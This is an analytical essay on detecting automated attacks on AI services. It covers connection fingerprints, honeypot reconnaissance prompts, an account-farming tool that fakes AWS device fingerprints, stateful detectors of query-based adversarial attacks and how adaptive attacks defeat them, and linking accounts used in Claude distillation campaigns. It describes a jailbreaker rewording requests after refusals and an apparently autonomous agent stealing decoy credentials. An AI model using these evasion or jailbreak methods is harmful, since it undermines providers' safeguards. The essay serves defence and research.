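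This kind of fingerprint identifies the networking software, which many programs may share. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) ran several web agents, programs that operate websites automatically, and recorded the JA4 code of each connection. It found 21 distinct codes and attributed the differences mainly to the networking library, such as BoringSSL in Chromium-based browsers. An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome can therefore have the same code as the browsers of millions of people. A single tool could also produce several codes, depending on the transport protocol and the state of the encrypted session, so a rule based on one test run may miss some of the tool's traffic.

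JA4H applies the same idea to the headers of a web request. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, somebody tried to make the servers connect to outside addresses, a common way of testing for a security flaw. Of the requests, which came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, 99% had the same JA4H code. The code begins "po11nn060000", meaning a POST request over version 1.1 of the web protocol, with six headers and no cookie, referring page or language preference. Browsers normally send a language preference, so the requests probably came from a script.

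GreyNoise thought the script was probably Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner, and that the people running it were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters. One rule would have caught nearly the whole campaign, whereas a defender blocking by address would have had to block 62 addresses. But the rule would probably have caught mostly researchers rather than criminals. The decoys also receive too little legitimate traffic to show how many legitimate scripts have the same code.

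### Test prompts, request order and timing

People who search for open model servers often send a short question to see whether anything answers. GreyNoise describes one such campaign that ran for eleven days from 28 December 2025. Two IP addresses tried more than 73 model endpoints and produced 80,469 sessions. The most common prompt was "hi" (32,716 times). Another asked how many states there are in the United States (27,778 times), and a longer version also asked "What is todays date?" and which model was answering (17,979 times).

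Zenity Labs, a security research group, ran decoys for Ollama and three other AI programs from 22 February to 3 June 2026. It lists "hi", "hello" and "ping" among the prompts that defenders should treat as reconnaissance. This makes sense for a private server that nobody should be contacting, but on a public chatbot it would flag a large share of customers. The three-question prompt would make a much better signature, because few people would happen to combine those questions and leave out the same apostrophe.

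The order of requests can distinguish a scanner from an application even when both send ordinary text. Zenity Labs found that visitors to its decoy servers typically checked first whether a server was running, then which models it offered, and finally what those models could do. An application is normally set up to use a particular model and starts with a real task. The decoys received about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that only checked whether a server was running. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, asked a model to identify itself. Around a thousand addresses instead requested the server's published list of models, which gave them the same information without prompting a model.

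Request counts can also help identify automated tools. One address sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times, and people don't divide their attention so evenly. But spread over the whole period, that would be about one request an hour to each model, roughly what a company's own monitoring software might send to check that a model was still running. On a real server, the defender would have to rule out such monitoring first. Another address sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests while trying 40 different keys, some of them placeholders from software manuals and default settings. The 40 keys are stronger evidence of an attack, because a monitoring program needs only one.

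Microsoft has alerts for both kinds of behaviour. One flags large numbers of identical requests to the same AI resource, which an attacker may send to run up the owner's bill. The other, still in preview, flags prompts meant to reveal a model's instructions, capabilities or safeguards. Microsoft rates this alert as low severity, which seems right because many customers ask such questions out of curiosity.

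Zenity Labs concluded that the activity it saw suggested a broad malicious campaign, partly because security databases had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because such databases also collect reports of scanning and could list a researcher who scans heavily. GreyNoise had better grounds for suspicion, since its sensors had recorded attempts from the two addresses in its case to exploit more than 200 other vulnerabilities.

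Timing helps show what kind of program is at work. A simple script tends to send requests at even intervals, while a person pauses irregularly. Computertrends reports an attack whose timing fitted neither pattern. The target was a MadPot decoy imitating a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI agents access to tools. The attacker used the right tool to steal fake credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. About a quarter of them came less than half a second after the previous one, but the longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and coincided with changes of strategy.

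AWS judged with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could have kept up the pace but not used tools its author had never seen. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one attack, and a person directing an agent might produce similar timing. Timing may become more useful as agents write more of their own attack code, because that code need not contain familiar prompts or names.

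### Kiro-account-manager, a worked example

Kiro-account-manager is an open-source desktop program that manages AWS Builder IDs and also creates them in bulk. These free accounts give access to Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, and through it to Anthropic's Claude. Dekker (2026) analysed the program in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, published on 5 November 2026.

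The operator chooses how many accounts to create in total and how many at once. The program completes the sign-up without a browser, reads the confirmation codes that AWS sends by email, retries failures and saves the accounts that work. It can send its traffic through residential proxies, which make it appear to come from household internet connections. Each free account has a usage cap, so the program also runs a reverse proxy that spreads requests across all the accounts. Software written for the OpenAI or Anthropic API can use these accounts as if they were a single paid key.

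Sellers on Telegram offer access through these accounts at 6% of Anthropic's price. Mentions of "kiro" in the channels that Dekker followed grew from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer, although mentions are only a rough guide to sales. Other resellers appear to use similar sources. Okta, an identity management company, thought a service called Poison Claude probably got its access through fraudulent registrations, when AWS was offering up to $200 in credits.

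Amazon tries to prevent automated sign-ups with a script on its sign-in page. The script collects details of the visitor's device and behaviour, encrypts them and sends them to AWS as a client fingerprint. Kiro-account-manager sends made-up details in the same format. Encryption doesn't stop this, and neither would changing the key, because any key that visitors' browsers can read is also available to other programs. Dekker points out that the encryption shows only that the data arrived intact, and calls the fingerprint "untrusted input".

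The same weakness affects anything that a client reports about itself. A server can directly observe the source address, the Client Hello and the arrival times of requests, though an attacker can influence all three. For the graphics card or the time zone, it has only the client's report. AWS can still use such a report if it checks the values against other evidence.

Identical fingerprints on a thousand accounts would be easy to notice, so the program varies them. It generates new behavioural values for each account and picks device details, such as the graphics card, from fixed lists. But it always sets the time zone to UTC+8, which includes China.

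This kind of variation makes each account look different but can leave a pattern across all of them. Because the code is public, a defender can read the lists of values the program can produce. The proportions may also reveal the program. Suppose it picks evenly from 20 graphics cards, so each appears on 5% of its accounts. If only 0.1% of real customers own a particular card on the list, that card will be 50 times as common among the program's accounts. A program that picks each detail separately may also produce combinations that no manufacturer sells, such as a graphics card that doesn't exist for the type of computer named in the user agent.

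The fixed time zone can conflict with the source address. An account set to UTC+8 on a household connection in Ohio might belong to a traveller, or to someone in Singapore using a privacy service. Suppose AWS receives 100,000 sign-ups, 1,000 of them from the program, and the time zone and address conflict in 95% of the program's sign-ups and 0.5% of the genuine ones. Flagging every mismatch would catch 950 fraudulent accounts and 495 real customers, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

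Suppose the rule also requires device details from the program's lists, and 2% of genuine customers happen to have such details. The rule still catches the 950 but now flags only about ten genuine customers. This assumes that the two coincidences are unrelated among genuine customers, which AWS would have to check on its own traffic. If many travellers carry the same popular laptop, for instance, the rule would flag more than ten. Connections between the accounts, such as shared mail domains, can be stronger evidence because they point to a common operator.

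The program's developer can change it in response to such rules. Changing the time zone is easy because it is a single value in the code. Keeping dozens of device details consistent takes more work, but attackers can avoid it by copying the details of real devices. Castle, which sells bot detection, warns that attackers replay real device fingerprints along with data in the format that commercial detection systems expect. It found fingerprinting scripts on 12.5% of the bot- and fraud-related websites it examined, but many of these scripts were for analytics or defence, so fewer sites harvested fingerprints for reuse. Castle has a commercial interest in the problem, but Dekker's findings support its warning that scripts and data formats are easier to copy when they stay the same.

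### What it costs an attacker to change a trace

Signatures work best against people who download a tool and run it unchanged. A signature takes hardly any computation to check, but it fails when the attacker changes the part it matches, and it cannot detect attacks that nobody has recorded. Computertrends reports that more than 70% of the AI exploits that MadPot caught in 2026 were new to its data. A new exploit may still arrive through a familiar program, and a signature for that program's connection fingerprint can then catch what a signature for the exploit's text would miss.

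Some traces are much harder to change than others. The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest and is a judgement from these cases, since none of them includes a measurement of attackers' effort.

| Trace | Cost to the attacker of altering it |
|---|---|
| Declared client name | Almost nothing, since it is a line of text |
| Default test prompts | Almost nothing, especially if a language model writes new ones |
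| Source address | A recurring bill for proxies or cloud machines |
| Request timing | Lower speed, which matters more to a large extraction campaign than to a small scan |
| Reported device details | Programming work to keep them consistent, or a supply of copied fingerprints |
| Connection fingerprint | Different networking software, or a real browser with the extra computing it needs |
| Steps that the task requires | Part of what the attack was meant to achieve |

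The steps in the last row are the hardest for attackers to avoid, because the attack depends on them. The operator in hrbrmstr's account used hundreds of names and several machines, but still had to try the stolen credentials to find out whether they worked. Waiting a day would have hidden the ten-second rhythm, though the owner might have cancelled the credentials first. An account farm has to complete the sign-up, and a reverse proxy has to forward its customers' requests. Ordinary customers do some of these things too, so a rule that detects a necessary step usually needs a second piece of evidence. A canary token is an exception, because its first use is enough.

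## Recognising attack algorithms from the sequence of their queries

Most attacks on a hosted classifier require many related queries, because the model's answers are the attacker's only source of information. Stateful detection looks for relations between queries, so it can recognise an attack algorithm that has no signature, even when each query looks harmless on its own.

### Why these attacks send so many similar queries

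Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign but doesn't have the model's parameters. The attacker can estimate the gradient by sending slightly altered copies of the picture and comparing the outputs. If the model returns only a label, most copies get the same label as the original, so each query provides very little information. NES, a well-known attack of this type, uses 200 queries by default to estimate the direction of one small step.

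Other attacks follow the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that has the desired label, such as a real speed limit sign. It moves this picture towards the stop sign in small steps and checks after each one that the label has not changed.

Both kinds of attack need queries that lie close together, because an attacker learns little about the boundary near any one picture from copies that differ too much. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than randomly chosen photographs were.

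A reviewer who saw a single one of these queries would find a slightly grainy stop sign, perhaps with the correct label. Only the last query in the series does any harm, and the attacker may have sent thousands before it. An attack prepared entirely on a substitute model produces no such series, so stateful detection cannot catch it.

### PRADA and the distribution of distances

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) presented an early detector of this kind for model extraction. Most of the extraction programs they studied start by sending a few real images to the target model and training a rough copy of it on the labels it returns. The programs then use the copy to compute synthetic images, often by changing earlier images by a fixed amount, and send those to the target for labelling too. As a result, many queries are almost the same distance from an earlier one.

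Ordinary queries should be less regular. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between a customer's queries to roughly follow one too, whatever the pictures showed.

For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest earlier query from the same customer that the model put in the same class, and records the distance. To save memory, it keeps only earlier queries that are far enough apart. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether numbers follow a normal distribution. The test computes:

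W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are constants based on what a sorted sample from a normal distribution would look like. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the defender chooses.

The tests used two models, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. On the digit model, with a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Each had begun with about 100 real images, so PRADA needed only about 20 to 30 synthetic ones. It caught a third attack after 5,560 queries, shortly after the attack switched from random images to a more deliberate search. None of the simulated customers set off an alarm.

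PRADA had more difficulty with traffic signs. It missed one of four attacks at a threshold of 0.87, the highest that produced no false alarms. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, with a reported false positive rate of 0.1%. But that rate leaves out customers who send a series of pictures of the same sign from a decreasing distance, as a self-driving car would. Such customers set off many false alarms, and they might be typical users of a traffic-sign model. The rate also applies to each block of 50 queries, so a customer who sends 6,000 queries has 120 chances to be wrongly flagged.

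An attacker can hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that make the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten dummy queries for every attack query, depending on the attack. Spreading the queries over enough accounts also defeats PRADA, because PRADA examines each account separately.

Later extraction programs don't produce this pattern, even though they weren't designed to avoid it. KnockoffNets sends ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection and trains a copy on the answers, so it doesn't need to alter earlier queries by a fixed amount. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack on models for digits and small photographs, and concluded that PRADA was unsuitable for detecting it or other general copying attacks. Although *D-ADD* proposes a rival defence, its conclusion is convincing because PRADA can detect only programs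 whose queries are unusual distances apart.

### Nearest neighbours

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) applied the idea to evasion attacks. They objected to PRADA's use of distances between raw pixels. Rotating a picture slightly can change a large share of its pixel values, so two pictures that look the same to a person may be far apart by this measure.

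They trained a neural network, called a similarity encoder, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers. In training, the encoder received pairs of pictures, some showing two versions of the same picture and others showing different pictures. Training reduced this quantity:

L = d(same)² + max(0, m² − d(different)²)

Here d is the distance between the two lists of numbers in a pair. The first term pulls versions of the same picture together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m.

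The detector stores the encoded queries from each account. When a new query arrives, it finds the k nearest stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1.0. A query whose three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an average of 0.3 and is flagged. A query with distances of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.1 has an average of 2.6 and passes.

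Averaging also helps avoid flagging a customer who happens to send two similar pictures. If the distances are 0.2, 2.6 and 3.1, the average is about 2.0 and the query passes, although a rule that used only the nearest neighbour would flag it.

Chen and colleagues used k = 50. A larger k allows a higher threshold for the same number of false positives, but the detector has to wait for more queries. In their tests, the benefit levelled off at around 50. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if they arrived in random order. They noted that a real service might need a lower false-positive rate.

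The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. NES needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one misleading picture and set off 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. The detector clears its stored queries after each detection, so with k = 50 it can flag at most one query in every 51. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also describes this limit. Dividing the query totals by 51 gives about 6,376 and 289, so the detector fired almost every time it could.

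Both attacks still succeeded in every trial, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection. The system is meant to ban the account each time, so the protection comes from the cost of replacing accounts. Producing one misleading picture with the Boundary Attack would use up 288 accounts. That may be too expensive for most attackers if each account requires a payment card or phone number, but it may not slow them down much if accounts are nearly free.

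Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and disguised each query before sending it. The most effective attack, which used a neural network to make the disguises, succeeded in 76% of trials and set off only 97 detections per misleading picture. The same attack set off 12 per picture against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, so with the encoder, the attacker needed about eight times as many accounts.

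An attacker who wanted to keep a single account could wait for the stored queries to expire. If the service kept them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with irrelevant pictures. At the prices Google charged for image recognition in 2019, that would cost about $1,500 per misleading picture, compared with about $20 without the defence. These estimates assume the attacker knows which queries would be flagged.

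The detector works only if the attacker cannot copy the model and prepare the attack elsewhere. To address this, Chen and colleagues combined it with a classifier trained to resist attacks computed on other models. This reduced the success of one such attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Blacklight and comparison across accounts

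Blacklight changed two parts of this design. It compares each query with those from all accounts, so an attacker's earlier queries still count after they open a new account. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender, so a customer whose query is flagged by mistake loses one answer.

Comparing everyone's queries requires a much faster search. According to Li and colleagues, comparing one photograph with a million stored photographs, pixel by pixel, took 23 minutes on a server. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a small fingerprint:

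1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It applies a one-way hash to each run, together with a secret random value called a salt. A hash turns the run into a number from which nobody can easily recover the original values.
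4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if more than 25 of the 50 also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, that changes about 0.33 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint (50 × 20 / 3,053), so two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical fingerprints. The salt prevents an attacker from working out which hashes Blacklight will keep.

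In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with Chen's detector on CIFAR-10. Chen's detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who kept querying after being detected succeeded in 78% to 100% of trials. Blacklight flagged 68.8% of the queries from the Boundary Attack and more than 96% from four other attacks, and none of the five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chen's detector, which clears its store of queries after every detection and so can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. Clearing the store makes sense only if the attacker loses an account with each detection.

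The peer-reviewed version, *Blacklight* (2022), tested eight attacks on four image datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took more queries, from 18 on the digits to 42 on ImageNet, because it approaches its target slowly and its early queries resemble each other less.

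Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images. Li and colleagues then tested it on pictures that naturally resemble each other. They sent 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 subjects, such as "teapot" or "snail", and Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% on average. The rate was 1.74% for frames from videos of celebrities. The researchers had removed exact duplicates first, so a real service would need a separate rule for customers who upload the same file twice. It could return the earlier answer, which would give an attacker no new information.

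| | PRADA | Detector by Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack it looks for | Extraction | Evasion | Evasion |
| What it stores | Selected pictures from each account | 256 numbers per query, for each account | 50 hashes per query, for all accounts together |
| Reason for an alarm | Distances do not follow a normal distribution | Average distance to 50 nearest queries is too small | More than half the hashes match an earlier query |
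| Earliest possible alarm | After about 100 queries | 51st query | 2nd query |
| False positives in tests | None on digits, many for repeated views of one traffic sign | Set at 0.1% of training pictures | Below 0.1% on test images, 1.74% on video frames |

None of the three detectors identifies the algorithm that triggered an alarm, but the stored sequence of queries can help an investigator narrow it down. Clusters of tiny changes around one picture suggest an algorithm that estimates gradients, while a gradual move from one picture to another suggests one that follows the decision boundary.

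### An attack that learns from being rejected

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four stateful defences, including Blacklight and Chen's detector, against adaptive versions of six known attacks. The unmodified attacks had a success rate of nearly 0% against the best defence, but the most effective adaptive versions reached nearly 100% against all four. This result held on several image datasets, with numbers of queries that the researchers considered practical. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after the researchers changed the defences in several ways.

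The weakness is that a rejection or ban shows the attacker that the defence flagged a query as too similar to an earlier one. An attacker who collects enough of these responses can learn the similarity limit. The attacks in Feng's tests required no knowledge of which defence a service used, or whether it used one at all.

Chen and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits per banned account, and expected that the attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder. They also suggested delaying bans so that the attacker would not know which query caused one. Blacklight reveals more because it rejects a suspicious query at once and lets the sender continue. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew Blacklight's main settings, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries, but those attackers used different methods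 from Feng's.

Making the threshold stricter does not solve the problem by itself, because it flags more honest customers who send similar pictures as well as more attack queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. They point out that designers usually choose the similarity measure and threshold by hand, based on what works in tests.

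In June 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* proposed a new detector in reply and tested it against Feng's method. Feng's attack still produced misleading pictures, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise. The paper argues that this much noise defeats the purpose of such an attack, and that any other attempt to evade the detector would need a similar amount. Some other adaptive attacks require knowledge of the model that an outsider could get only by sending many similar queries, which a stateful defence would probably flag.

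The measured result is useful, but the claim about all future attacks is a prediction by the detector's own designers. Designers of earlier defences also reported that their systems withstood adaptive attacks, but a new adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues then defeated them. How much the noise matters also depends on the application. It may expose a forged picture that a person will look at. If a factory's classifier sorts photographs that nobody sees, a grainy picture may work as well as a clean one. The phishing pages described earlier got past a detector even though their blurring and cropping were plainly visible.

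Stateful detection still has some value against an adaptive attacker. An attack that learns from rejections must trigger some, so an account with an unusual number of rejections is worth investigating. Stateful detection also easily catches attackers who run older programs unchanged.

### Sequences of prompts to a language model

The idea carries over most easily to text when an attack changes a few words at a time, because consecutive queries then overlap heavily. Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. They replaced each word with a list of numbers representing its meaning, then hashed runs of these numbers as they had hashed runs of pixels. *Blacklight* reports that this version flagged three such attacks at the second query and caught more than 99.7% of all attack queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

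Prompts to a chatbot are harder to compare, because an attacker model can express the same forbidden request as a poem, a legal question or a scene from a play, with hardly any words in common. Unrelated customers of one application may also send nearly identical prompts, as with the shopkeepers and their bookkeeping add-on.

Suppose a translation app puts a 60-word instruction before each customer's 20-word text, and a detector hashes every run of ten words. Of the 71 runs in the full prompt, 51 lie entirely within the instruction. Prompts from any two customers therefore share about 72% of their runs, and a rule that flags prompts with more than half their runs in common would flag all the customers. But if an attacker rewords a request so that every run of ten words contains at least one change, the two versions share no runs, and the detector treats them as unrelated.

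The defender could remove known templates before the comparison, which would help with the translation app but discard some of the best evidence of extraction campaigns like the one Anthropic described. A defender might therefore make two comparisons, one of templates to find coordinated extraction and one of the remaining text to find repeated attempts at the same request.

For the second comparison, the defender could train an encoder on paraphrases, as Chen's group trained theirs on altered versions of the same picture. The encoder would place rewordings close together even if they shared few words. It would also place ordinary users' queries close together when they asked about the same news story or homework question, so the defender would need more evidence than similarity.

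Refusals can provide that evidence. Suppose forty students each ask a chatbot to explain the same chemistry problem. Their questions mean nearly the same thing, and the model answers nearly all of them. Suppose instead that one account sends forty versions of a request for help making a poison. The model refuses the first 36, and each new version keeps whatever wording got the longest reply last time. The distances between the prompts might be the same in both cases, but only the account asking about poison adjusts its prompts in response to the model's refusals.

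*From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector in which several AI agents share a memory bank of "security signatures". The system uses this memory to recognise known attack patterns quickly, while the agents analyse new ones. This keeps part of the stateful approach, because earlier attacks affect how the system judges a new prompt. A memory of known attacks can help it recognise a jailbreak that has already appeared elsewhere, but without a record of each user's queries, it would not necessarily notice that an account had spent the past hour searching for a new one.

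Many other detectors judge each prompt separately. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) lists methods that examine a model's internal values, gradients or output probabilities. Others alter the prompt to see whether the answer stays consistent, or ask another language model to classify the prompt. The same paper found that detectors based on a fixed part of the model's internals failed against attackers who adapted to them. A record of earlier attempts could complement these methods, since an attacker adapting to a detector usually has to try several prompts. The record would not help if the attacker made all those attempts on a downloaded model.

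### The cost of remembering queries

Storing past queries is fairly cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent Google's image service the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing the encoded versions would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month at 2019 prices. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a service with a billion queries a day would need about 1.6 terabytes for each day of queries it kept.

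Searching the store can be a bigger problem. With a million stored queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to process a new CIFAR-10 picture on a desktop computer. Chen's detector took 12 seconds and PRADA 3.4 seconds when all the queries belonged to one account. A detector that compares the meanings of texts is more like Chen's than Blacklight, because it has to look for approximate neighbours instead of exact matches between hashes. Faster approximate searches exist, but they can miss some neighbours.

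A larger store also gives each new query more chances to match an earlier one by accident. Blacklight wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of pictures in the standard tests, but 0.37% when Li and colleagues sent a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the store. A large commercial service could receive far more than a million queries between resets, so it would have to measure its own false positive rate.

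Storing queries also creates a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues warned against keeping users' queries for longer than necessary, and gave privacy as one reason for storing encoded versions instead of complete pictures. PRADA keeps some of the actual pictures, up to about 30 megabytes for a customer who sends 6,000 traffic-sign queries. Blacklight's hashes reveal much less. Someone who stole them could not easily reconstruct a picture, though anyone who also had the salt could check whether a particular picture had been sent. Replacing the salt at each reset limits that risk.

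Text is more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble. An encoder that recognises paraphrases has to preserve the subject of a prompt, so its output can expose that subject even if the service deletes the original words. An employee, an intruder or a court with access to the stored encodings could search for everyone who has asked about a particular medical condition. Separating the encoded prompts from account names would reduce the risk, but the defender needs a way to reconnect them to act on an alarm.

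Storing queries for less time better protects customers' privacy but makes waiting easier for attackers. In tests by Li and colleagues, the fastest attack that stopped after each rejection and resumed after the next reset needed 1,092 resets on average. That would take about six and a half weeks with hourly resets, three years with daily resets and 21 years with weekly resets. A chatbot provider could keep most prompts for an hour or a day and retain longer records only for accounts with repeated refusals. A patient attacker could still avoid triggering the longer storage, but the provider would no longer need to keep a long record of every customer's questions.

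## Linking the accounts that one operator runs

PRADA and the detector by Chen and colleagues examine each account separately, so an operator with enough accounts can keep all of them below the alarm level. Blacklight compares queries across accounts, but it looks for near-copies, and an extraction campaign can consist of millions of different questions. To recognise such a campaign, the defender has to work out which accounts one operator runs and judge their traffic together.

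### How an operator spreads the work

An extraction pipeline takes the next prompt from a queue and sends it through whichever account in its pool has allowance left. When the provider bans an account, an account farm registers a replacement. Anthropic calls such networks of accounts "hydra clusters". These networks also reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic may not see the sign-up and payment records.

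Spreading requests across many accounts keeps each account's traffic small. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of running an extraction campaign from 22 April to 5 June. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Each account therefore averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day. Someone who uses a chatbot at work could send that many, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop many paying customers.

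This average assumes that every account ran for the whole period. An account that lasted a week would have needed about 165 requests a day to reach 1,150, which is still normal for a programmer with a coding assistant.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives enough figures to repeat the calculation for other cases. The daily averages below are rounded. The average for Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is based on the assumption that all the exchanges went through the accounts Anthropic counted.

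| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 45 days | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 850 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would have affected the last two cases and missed the other three. It would also have affected customers whose AI agents make hundreds of calls in an afternoon.

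### The campaigns of 2026

Three American developers reported extraction attempts in February 2026. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo warning that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models and those of other leading American companies. Anthropic published the most detailed report, in which it attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

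MiniMax generated about four fifths of this traffic, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's campaign produced over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. It used several types of account, which made it harder for Anthropic to link them.

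DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at over 150,000 exchanges. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers against criteria, so that the scores could guide another model's training. The campaign's accounts shared payment methods, and Anthropic thought the operator had synchronised them to balance the load, get more answers and avoid detection.

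By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published totals for five of them. Alibaba's was the largest, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. This total overlaps with the June letter's, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. At least 122 million exchanges must be missing from the earlier count. If they all came after 5 June, they average about 2.2 million a day, which is consistent with the reported peak of nearly 3 million.

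Alibaba's program added the same instruction to each request, which was for Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. The program used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. Anthropic doesn't explain how the pools relate to the almost 25,000 accounts in its letter, but that total may include already banned accounts that the operator had replaced.

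Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Its only figure for forwarded requests is the one for Moonshot in the table, almost 300,000 in ten days, but Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats both totals as forwarded customer requests.

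Forwarded requests are hard to recognise by their wording because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Xiaomi's traffic was similarly hard to recognise because the company replayed its customers' conversations with its own models. In such cases, defenders rely more on what the accounts share, such as payment records and connections.

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two developers. It said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, so there are no SenseTime accounts to find. MiniMax had set up a shell company that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic inferred that the company was meant to collect its customers' exchanges.

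### Accounts as a graph

A defender can represent the accounts as a graph. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that have enough in common, such as a payment card, device, source address or prompt template. A group of accounts with many lines between them may have a single operator.

Comparing every pair would take too long, because a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. The defender can instead build an index that lists, for each card or address, the accounts that have used it, and compare only accounts that appear on the same short list. The list for a popular browser version is too long to narrow the search, but the browser version can still help the defender judge a pair found another way.

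A shared attribute should count for more when unrelated accounts rarely share it. The usual weight for a match is:

w = log₁₀( P(match | same operator) / P(match | different operators) )

The first probability is the chance that two accounts run by one operator share the attribute, and the second is the chance that two unrelated accounts do. Statisticians use the same weighting in record linkage, for example to decide whether entries in two hospital databases describe the same patient. If the attributes are independent, the defender can add their weights.

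Suppose a service has a million accounts and knows that one of them belongs to an operator who runs 1,000. The operator uses one card and one browser version for all of them. An unrelated account has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing the card and a 1 in 5 chance of sharing the browser version. The card has a weight of 5, and the browser version about 0.7. Seven independent attributes as common as the browser version would together weigh slightly less than the card.

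A search for the card finds the operator's other 999 accounts and about ten unrelated ones. A search for the browser version finds the same 999 along with almost 200,000 unrelated ones. Banning everyone on the second list would remove a fifth of the service's customers.

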